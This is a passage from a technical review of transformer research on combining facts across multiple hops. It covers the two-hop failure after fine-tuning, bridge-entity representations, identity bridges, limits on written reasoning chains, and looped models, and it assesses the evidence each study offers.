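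They generated 693 chains of this kind and worded each question in 30 ways. For 450 chains, the training data included the single facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written steps. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the two-hop questions about them formed the test. Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and did well on the test when they could write "Hay" first. Without written steps, all four scored at chance. The two open-weight models were not close to the right answers, since their loss on the right cities was about the same as on cities taken from other questions.

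### Two repairs that failed

One possible cause is that the model stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, so it identifies Hay too late to use it. The same timing problem has been proposed to explain failures on ordinary facts. But if facts were stored at random depths, they would be in the right order about half the time, so this problem alone should leave accuracy near 50%.

The researchers also tried to make Llama 3 8B store the first facts in earlier layers than the second facts. They trained layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, then trained every layer on two-hop questions, and went through these stages twice. The model still could not combine the facts. The test was imperfect because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, and the last stage may have moved some facts to other layers.

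Their other repair rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity. An extra term in the loss pushed the state at layer 10, where the question finishes describing Russ's spouse, towards "Hay":

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - c \log \text{lens}(h_{10})[\text{Hay}]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss and $c$ is 0.01. The model learned to represent the bridge entity on the training questions but not on the test questions, so the experiment can't show whether a model that represented Hay would have completed the second hop.

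### Why "two-hop curse" was too strong

The paper's earlier title was *The Two-Hop Curse*. The later version makes a narrower claim, because models can combine new facts under other conditions.

When both facts in a chain always appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B answered some of the test questions without writing out intermediate steps. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the first and last entities in the chain, such as Russ and Showing, then appear together, and the model can learn to associate them directly. Llama also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt included both facts along with the facts from ten other chains.

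The best evidence comes from chains that join a new fact to one the model already knew. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B new facts, such as that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the new fact over 99% of the time and the fact it already knew about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, well above chance but far below the roughly 65% expected if it always combined the facts it recalled. A shortcut can't explain this, because no training text connected the woman with Scala's creator.

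The failure is therefore specific to pairs of facts that a model learns separately through fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues also warn against mistaking a model's use of shortcuts on real facts for reasoning.

They suggest that the problem arises because the bridge entity has two roles. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use "Hay" as an input. An internal state that is good for producing the name may be useless for looking up a fact about Hay. Writing out the name avoids the problem because the written name becomes an ordinary input. They can't explain why the problem is less severe when one of the facts comes from pretraining.

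### Which hop has to be familiar

Small models trained from scratch provide clearer evidence because researchers control all their training data. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-layer GPT-2 on random facts about symbolic entities. Some facts, here called *practised*, appeared both alone and in two-hop training questions, while others, here called *isolated*, appeared only alone.

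The model first memorised its training data. After much more training, it could answer new two-hop questions that joined two practised facts. Later, it could answer questions that began with an isolated fact and ended with a practised one, but it never learned to answer questions that ended with an isolated fact.

A model needs training questions that use a fact in the second hop to learn to use it there. When Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second hop of every training question but kept them in first hops, the model failed the test questions that used those facts in the second hop. The more often a fact appeared in the second hop during training, the earlier the model learned to use it there.

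The first hop is easier because the model's state after "Russ's spouse" is the same whether the question ends there or continues with "birthplace". Training on the single fact therefore shapes the state used in the two-hop question. Training on Hay's birthplace doesn't help with the second hop in the same way, because that question starts from the written name rather than from a state that the model computed.

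### Clusters of bridge entities

Several questions can lead to the same bridge entity. Hay might be one person's spouse and another's teacher. Ye and colleagues measured how similar the model's states were across such questions, at layer 5 and the position of the first relation:

$$\text{cohesion} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h_i, \bar{h})$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the states for one bridge entity, reached through different practised facts, and $\bar{h}$ is their average. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Cohesion rose as the model learned to combine practised facts. The states reached through isolated facts joined the same clusters later, as the model learned to use those facts in the first hop.

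Clustering tracked success much better than readability with the logit lens did. The logit lens found the bridge entity in 92% of cases for practised facts before the model could answer new two-hop questions. Ye and colleagues conclude that clustering is necessary but not sufficient, since in larger models and on three-hop questions the clusters formed well before accuracy rose. The evidence that clustering is necessary is mostly that it rose together with accuracy, which could have a common cause.

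Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a causal test in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a similar 8-layer model and replaced the bridge entity's state in a two-hop question with a state for the same entity from a different single fact. Early in training, this usually changed a right answer to a wrong one. Later, the answer stayed right, first with states from practised facts and then with states from isolated ones. The timing matched the improvements on the two kinds of question, which suggests that the upper layers had learned to treat the states as interchangeable.

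### What the upper layers fail to learn

Clustering explains the successes but not why isolated facts fail in the second hop, since the bridge entity is well represented in those cases too. Zhang and colleagues trace this failure to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model reads "Hay, birthplace", its lower layers retrieve Showing, and its upper layers only convert that into an output. On the two-hop question, the lower layers find Hay, so the upper layers have to retrieve Showing, which they haven't learned to do from any training example.

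To check this, the researchers used a single matrix to predict the model's final state from its layer-5 state. This worked almost perfectly for single facts, as expected if the upper layers merely convert a finished answer, but much less well for two-hop questions. The difference fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that a missing lookup causes the failures.

A training experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained only the upper layers, giving them the isolated facts directly as internal states instead of written names. The model became much better at two-hop questions that end with an isolated fact, although it was trained on no new two-hop questions, so the rest of the computation must already have been in place.

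They also ran the same four layers twice, so that a fact learned in the first pass is available in the second. Accuracy reached 97% when only the second fact was isolated and 84% when both were. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. Sharing the layers also made the computed representation of the bridge entity more similar to the representation of its written name. The cosine similarity between the computed state at layer 5 and the written name's state at layer 1 was about zero in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

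Both studies found that an isolated fact can serve as a first hop but not as a second, and that success depends on consistent states for the bridge entity. They are not fully independent, because Zhang and colleagues reused the test categories from the earlier study. Ye and colleagues had identified the missing practice, and Zhang and colleagues locate it in the upper layers.

This also fits the fictional-fact experiments. The 243 test chains each joined two isolated facts, which the small models never managed to do. The Scala questions joined an isolated fact to one that Llama may well have used as a second hop in pretraining. If so, a known first fact followed by a newly taught second one should be harder, but Balesni and colleagues tested only the reverse order. The comparison is loose because each fictional spouse was the answer to only one single-fact question, while each symbolic entity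 was the answer to about 20.

### The identity bridge

If the model treats "Hay" as an output as unrelated to "Hay" as an input, training could connect the two directly. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, added examples in which the model sees a bridge entity and has to repeat it, which they call an *identity bridge*. The rest of the training data contained only single facts, with no two-hop questions.

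With one relation per hop, models built like GPT-2, LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma answered nearly all the two-hop questions. When the researchers kept the repetition examples for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy closely followed the share they kept. Accuracy fell steadily as they increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine.

Lin and colleagues argue that the models had learned a shortcut from the subject to the answer. They show how this works in a one-layer model that simply adds up the scores each input token gives to each possible output. These numbers are invented for illustration:

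| Input token | Hay | Another person | Showing | Another city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Spouse | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Birthplace | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

The relations only select people or cities, and Showing wins because Russ gives it one extra point. That point comes from the way the model trains. Gradient descent favours the matrix of scores $W$ that solves

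$$\min_W \tfrac{1}{2} \|W\|_*^2$$

while keeping every right answer at least 1 point ahead of every wrong one. The *nuclear norm* $\|W\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it is smaller when rows share a pattern. With the identity bridge, Hay's row has high scores for both Hay and Showing. Russ's row also has a high score for Hay, so the cheapest solution gives it some of Hay's preference for Showing too. Under certain assumptions, the researchers prove that this model always answers the two-hop questions correctly with the identity bridge and always fails without it.

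Larger models showed signs of the same association. After fine-tuning on single facts, they gave the right answer a higher probability even when the prompt left out the first relation, as in "the novel was born in the city of". Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining supplies a natural identity bridge, since language models can repeat names. But Llama 3 8B scored at chance even though it can presumably repeat "Hay" too, so being able to copy a name is evidently not enough.

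Adding identity bridges to the single facts in the training data also failed to extend the one-layer model to three hops, but adding two-hop examples worked, with or without the bridges. Lin and colleagues did not report the same test on a full transformer, which might have done better.

### From two written hops to three

Training a model to write the bridge entity before the answer removes most of these difficulties. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) did this with small transformers. A two-layer model correctly answered 99.4% of questions that combined two isolated facts. An eight-layer model that did not write the bridge entity still could not answer such questions after millions of training steps.

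The written examples had to be accurate, especially in the first hop. Putting a wrong bridge entity in 5% of the two-hop training examples cut accuracy on isolated facts to 51.3%, while putting a wrong final answer in 5% of them left it at 97.8%.

Models trained on one and two written hops could not write the three names in order when given a person and three relations. They did well when Yao and colleagues split each problem into two overlapping parts. The first part asked for hops one and two, and the second started from the correct first bridge entity and asked for hops two and three.

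The models therefore had the facts and could perform every step, but had not learned to continue to a third hop. The split test also made the task easier, because the researchers divided the problem and supplied the starting point for the second part. When they added three-hop examples to the training data, accuracy rose above 90%, including on isolated facts.

### What the training set must contain

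Researchers can also teach isolated facts in the second-hop role without including them in two-hop questions. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) does this by changing where a fact appears in the input. In the two-hop question "Russ, spouse, birthplace", the model works out at the second position that Russ's spouse is Hay, then reads "birthplace" at the third. The single fact "Hay, birthplace" occupies the first and second positions, but adding a meaningless placeholder in front moves it to the second and third.

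They trained an 8-layer GPT-2 on 200 entities and 20 relations. All the training sets included every single fact in its usual form, and they differed in what else they contained:

| Two-hop questions on practised facts | Facts repeated with the placeholder | Questions joining two isolated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | Almost all wrong |
| Yes | Isolated only | Failed |
| Yes | All practised, some isolated | Partly solved |
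| Yes | All | Solved |
| No | All | Failed |

Moving the isolated facts was not enough by itself. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts link the new format to the two-hop questions, and that the isolated facts then benefit from sharing that format. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the upper layers may already store the practised facts for use in two-hop questions. If the model reused that store for the new format, it would put the isolated facts there too. Patching could test this.

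They also tried an identity bridge without any two-hop questions, and accuracy was zero even on practised facts. Their data had 20 relations available at either hop, so this result is consistent with the decline that Lin and colleagues saw as they added relations.

To teach a model to answer without written steps, a training set therefore needs the single facts, some two-hop questions, and practice with each fact in the second-hop role if the model will have to use it there. A fact needed only as a first hop can appear alone if enough other facts are practised. Ye and colleagues' model learned to use isolated facts this way when they made up 20% of the total, but not when they made up 50% or 70%. On three-hop questions, every hop after the first had to use practised facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) likewise found that models could combine facts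 about an entity only if that entity had appeared in combined examples.

These requirements may be hard to meet at scale. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, Venuto and Venuto's model had not reached full accuracy by the end of training, and including only some of the isolated facts in the new format gave no benefit.

A similar approach works for teaching new facts to language models. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the two-hop failure to fine-tuning, which stores a fact as an answer to output, while the second hop needs to read it as an entity. When the researchers stored new facts in that readable form, the model combined them more often than it combined facts it already knew.

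## Do attention and layer count set a fixed limit?

A model that writes out its steps doesn't have to combine facts in a single pass, but a long chain of steps can still go wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (ICML 2026) argues that attention limits how long such a chain can stay correct and that training can't remove the limit. If so, models should use ordinary programs for long problems that need exact answers.

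In its main test, a model gets a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and must put it into a target order by swapping neighbours, writing out the list after every swap. A problem's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and ranges from 1 to 60. The test covered twelve models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. On problems deeper than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% unaided and 76–94% when they could call a search program.

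### From spreading attention to a 50% horizon

The argument starts from attention. As the written text grows, attention spreads over more tokens, so the model reads the current list less reliably. The risk of error at step $d$ therefore rises:

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma \frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the baseline risk and $\gamma / L_{\text{eff}}$ is the increase per step. For GPT-4o the fitted values are 0.02 and 0.001, so the risk is 2.1% at the first step and 5% at the thirtieth. The chance of getting $m$ steps right in a row is then at most

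$$\exp\left(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

Without its second term, the formula would be close to the geometric model. By this formula, GPT-4o's accuracy falls to 95% at 2.4 steps, 80% at 9 steps and 50% at about 22 steps. Across the twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% at 19 to 31 steps.

The researchers offer two findings to link this curve to attention. In five open-weight models, the entropy of attention rose as the text grew longer, and its correlation with accuracy was −0.68 to −0.74. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length raised its accuracy beyond depth 20 only from 18.4% to 19.3%.

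### Is attention the cause?

The correlation is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because entropy and accuracy both change with depth. Comparing different attempts at the same step would be more informative, since it would show whether more widely spread attention goes with more mistakes.

Entropy also rises automatically as the text gets longer, by up to 0.06 bits between steps 22 and 23, which is the increase for a head that attends equally to everything. The measured rise was 0.023 to 0.031 bits per step, so attention could have spread this much without becoming any less selective.

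In any case, the measured rise in entropy is too small for the theory. To match GPT-4o's fitted curve, the risk of error has to grow by about 5% of its starting value per step. Entropy starts at about 4.2 bits and grows by 0.023 bits per step, or roughly 0.5%, which is about 11% of the required growth. The other 89% would have to come from falling attention to the tokens that state the current list, which the researchers did not measure separately.

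The researchers conclude that attention's total capacity is not the constraint either. They estimate that one layer's attention can carry about 18,425 bits in a model with GPT-3's number of heads, while specifying the order of 16 items takes 44.3 bits. They suggest that the amount of capacity a model can use at each step shrinks instead, but they have not derived this from their capacity result and describe the connection as an open problem.

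They also found that cutting Llama 3.3 70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 barely changed its horizon. This is weak evidence about attention, because the model's answers averaged about 1,400 tokens, so most would have fitted into the smaller window.

The horizon also varies by model. It was 19 or 20 steps for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 28 for those with 70 or 72 billion. The researchers fit this with the square root of the model's width, but parameter count fits the four models at least as well. The 28-step figure is also puzzling. Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o solved almost the same share of problems beyond depth 20 (27.8% and 28.3%), yet their reported horizons are 28 and 22. Under the error formula, a model with a horizon of 28 should have solved at least 37% of them.

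The strongest reason to doubt a general limit of about 30 steps is GPT-5's result in Sinha and colleagues' test. It could usually add more than 2,000 numbers correctly. A running total is simpler than a list of 16 items, but it also has to be exact, and one mistake would make it wrong.

### Attention left on earlier problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) offer a different kind of evidence that attention becomes diluted. They gave models several unrelated competition mathematics problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. All five open-weight models (7 to 120 billion parameters) did worse on the last problem when they had to solve others first. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better.

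Golikov and colleagues then measured attention in three of the open-weight models as they solved a fourth problem. In the middle and late layers, 10–16.5% of attention went to the three earlier problems and their solutions, which were irrelevant to the fourth. They conclude that earlier reasoning interferes with later reasoning and that future models need a way to clear it.

The drop in accuracy is useful evidence, because the last problem doesn't get harder when others come before it. The attention figures don't explain the drop. The three earlier problems and their solutions probably made up most of the text but received only 16.5% of the attention, far less than if it had been spread evenly, so the models were mostly attending to other text. The study also didn't compare attention in right and wrong answers, and a model might do less reasoning on its fourth problem. A better test would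 block attention to the earlier problems while the model solves the last one. If dilution causes the drop, accuracy should return to its level when that problem is given alone.

### What fine-tuning changed

The small gain from fine-tuning is the main evidence in *The Deterministic Horizon* that training can't remove the limit. The researchers argue that fine-tuning can lower the baseline risk $\epsilon_0$ but not the rate at which risk grows with depth, and they predicted a gain of less than 3 points beyond depth 20.

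Their own formula implies a larger gain. A lower baseline risk helps at every step, so its benefit compounds. The last column below shows the accuracy to expect if $\epsilon_0$ fell by just enough to explain the improvement on the shortest problems, assuming an even spread of depths within each row:

| Depth | Before | After | Expected from a lower $\epsilon_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 86.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
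| 11–20 | 61.2% | 64.9% | 74% |
| 21–30 | 27.7% | 29.3% | 38% |
| 31–40 | 16.5% | 16.9% | 26% |
| Over 40 | 6.4% | 6.6% | 12% |

Beyond depth 20, this comes to a gain of about 9 points, ten times the observed gain. The actual gains look more like a one-off improvement. Accuracy rose by 2–7% of its earlier value at every depth, as it might if the model had learned to format its answers properly or to stop declaring success too early. If so, fine-tuning hardly changed the risk per step, even on short problems. This training run would then have failed to teach the skill, which doesn't rule out that other training could.

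The run was also limited to one model and one learning rate, though the researchers varied the mix of easy and hard problems, with little effect. The training solutions showed each swap and the resulting list, but no reasoning about which swap to choose. As the researchers say, it would take larger models and more data to tell whether the limit comes from the model or the data.

### Why a small edit could succeed where this failed

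Jin and colleagues' single-layer edit does not contradict this null result. Their edited models followed references already in the prompt and answered in one pass. In the swap experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to find a series of swaps and write hundreds of tokens, any of which could introduce an error. The swap experiment also trained the model to imitate whole solutions, while Jin and colleagues trained on the final answer alone. They found that moving the edit by a few layers could remove nearly all of its benefit, and the swap experiment did not vary which layers it trained.

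Researchers could compare the two approaches on one task. They could give Llama 3.1 8B a list of fixed length and the swaps to apply, so that the task required no search, and have it write the list after each swap. They would train three versions on the same problems of up to 20 swaps: one with the edit at an early layer, one with the edit at a late layer, and one with all its weights trainable. They would then test each version on longer problems and measure the error rate at each step among answers that were correct before that step.

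If attention sets a fixed limit, that rate should climb equally fast in all three versions. If it climbs more slowly only with the early edit, the location of the training matters. Repeating the test with the model choosing its own swaps would show how much of the difficulty comes from searching.

### Storing facts or storing answers

When the facts are in the weights, theory gives a firmer limit, but it concerns storage. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* counts the bits a model needs in order to answer every $k$-hop question in a single pass without error. Suppose there are $N$ people and $R$ relations, the vector for one name holds $D$ bits, and the attention and MLP weights hold $W$ bits. One of the paper's two lower bounds is

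$$W \geq p\left[R^k(\log_2 N - 1) - D\right] - RD, \quad p = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{2R^{2k}} \right\rfloor$$

With $R$ relations and $k$ hops, each person is the starting point of $R^k$ questions. If the vector for a person's name can hold all the answers, the other weights need to store very little; otherwise, they must store more. For example, with a million people, ten relations and two hops, a 500-bit vector can hold a person's ten single facts, at about 20 bits each, but not the answers to all 100 two-hop questions. The other weights must then hold at least 65,000 bits.

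That is tiny for a current model. At three hops the bound disappears, because $p$ is zero unless there are at least two million people. The bound therefore can't explain why real models fail at three hops. The formula also doesn't include the number of layers.

The paper's two designs for single-pass answers use one layer per hop. The design with short vectors needs a wide MLP in every layer, so each layer in effect stores its own copy of the facts. A model that ran one layer several times could presumably use a single copy, as long as it tracked which relation came next.

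### Running the same layers again

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models on facts about 200 entities and ten relations. The models ran the same four layers up to eight times. Each question gave an entity and a list of relations, and the model had to name the entity at the end of the chain. Each time the model reached 95% accuracy on the current chain length, training added chains one hop longer.

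The models could follow longer chains than any in training, but only when they ran more loops than in training:

| Loops in training | Longest chain learned in training | Longest chain with extra loops | Longest chain after training on up to 12 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 17 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 | 19 |

Ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 layers did not solve chains longer than those they were trained on. They also learned shorter chains than looped models that passed the data through the same number of layers. One looped model, trained with a varying number of loops, needed more than 1.3 million updates to learn four hops but then reached 19 hops with very little extra training. Most of the difficulty was apparently in learning the repeated step.

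In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained on up to 40 hops seemed to manage 80, but patching showed that they were working out the answer from the last few relations. Kohli and colleagues then changed the data so that each relation paired every entity with a different one, which made the whole chain necessary for finding the answer.

In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the six-loop model follows the chain. On ten-hop questions, they replaced the part of its internal state that encoded one intermediate entity with the same part from another question. After replacements at loops 2 to 5, the model gave the answer that followed from the new entity in 79–97% of cases. Equally large changes in random directions were far less effective. When the replacement came from a question that reached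 the same entity by another route, the answer stayed the same more than 99% of the time.

Massoli and colleagues also found that the depth at which a model retrieves a fact depends on its training. In models with eight loops, single facts about 20,000 people became almost fully readable after about four loops, while facts about 100,000 people took nearly seven. When they trained models to give the answer after every loop, the facts were almost fully readable after the first. Storing more facts therefore did not have to cause late retrieval, which may explain failures in ordinary models.

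### How looped models break down

In Kohli and colleagues' models, extra loops eventually did harm. The right answer's lead over its closest rival grew with each loop, peaked and then shrank, a problem the researchers call *overthinking*. The peak was lower on longer chains, so a few unnecessary loops were more likely to change the answer. Training with a varying number of loops slowed the decline. The outcome also depended on how the researchers set the starting weights. With the usual random ones, five runs of one design gave very different results, and two showed no overthinking.

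Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked for the cause in two kinds of three-layer looped model, trained on chains of up to 11 hops. One kind holds the current entity at a fixed position and selects the next relation at each loop. When the prompt contained 29 relations, it got only 5.5% of hops right in a stretch just beyond the training length. The researchers then replaced the state holding the entity with the one from the same loop of a shorter version of the prompt, leaving the relations in the long prompt unchanged. Accuracy on the next hop rose to 83.6%, so the main fault was in the state holding the entity. The internal signal marking which relation to use next also faded further along the chain.

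The other kind, based on Kohli and colleagues' design, passes the entity from one relation's position to the next. Here an entity could remain readable in the state but in a form that the next step could no longer use. In one test, the logit lens still identified the entity 97% of the time after several more loops, but the probability of the correct next entity had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding one fixed vector to the state brought that probability back to 0.70.

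Neither kind reliably recovered from a mistake, so errors accumulated as the chains grew, similar to what *The Deterministic Horizon* describes for written reasoning. Liang and colleagues also located a damaged state and repaired it, which that paper did not do. Their models are tiny and represent each entity with a single token, so larger looped models may fail for other reasons. But the much larger Ouro-1.4B could also follow only shorter chains when Jin and colleagues ran it for too many loops.
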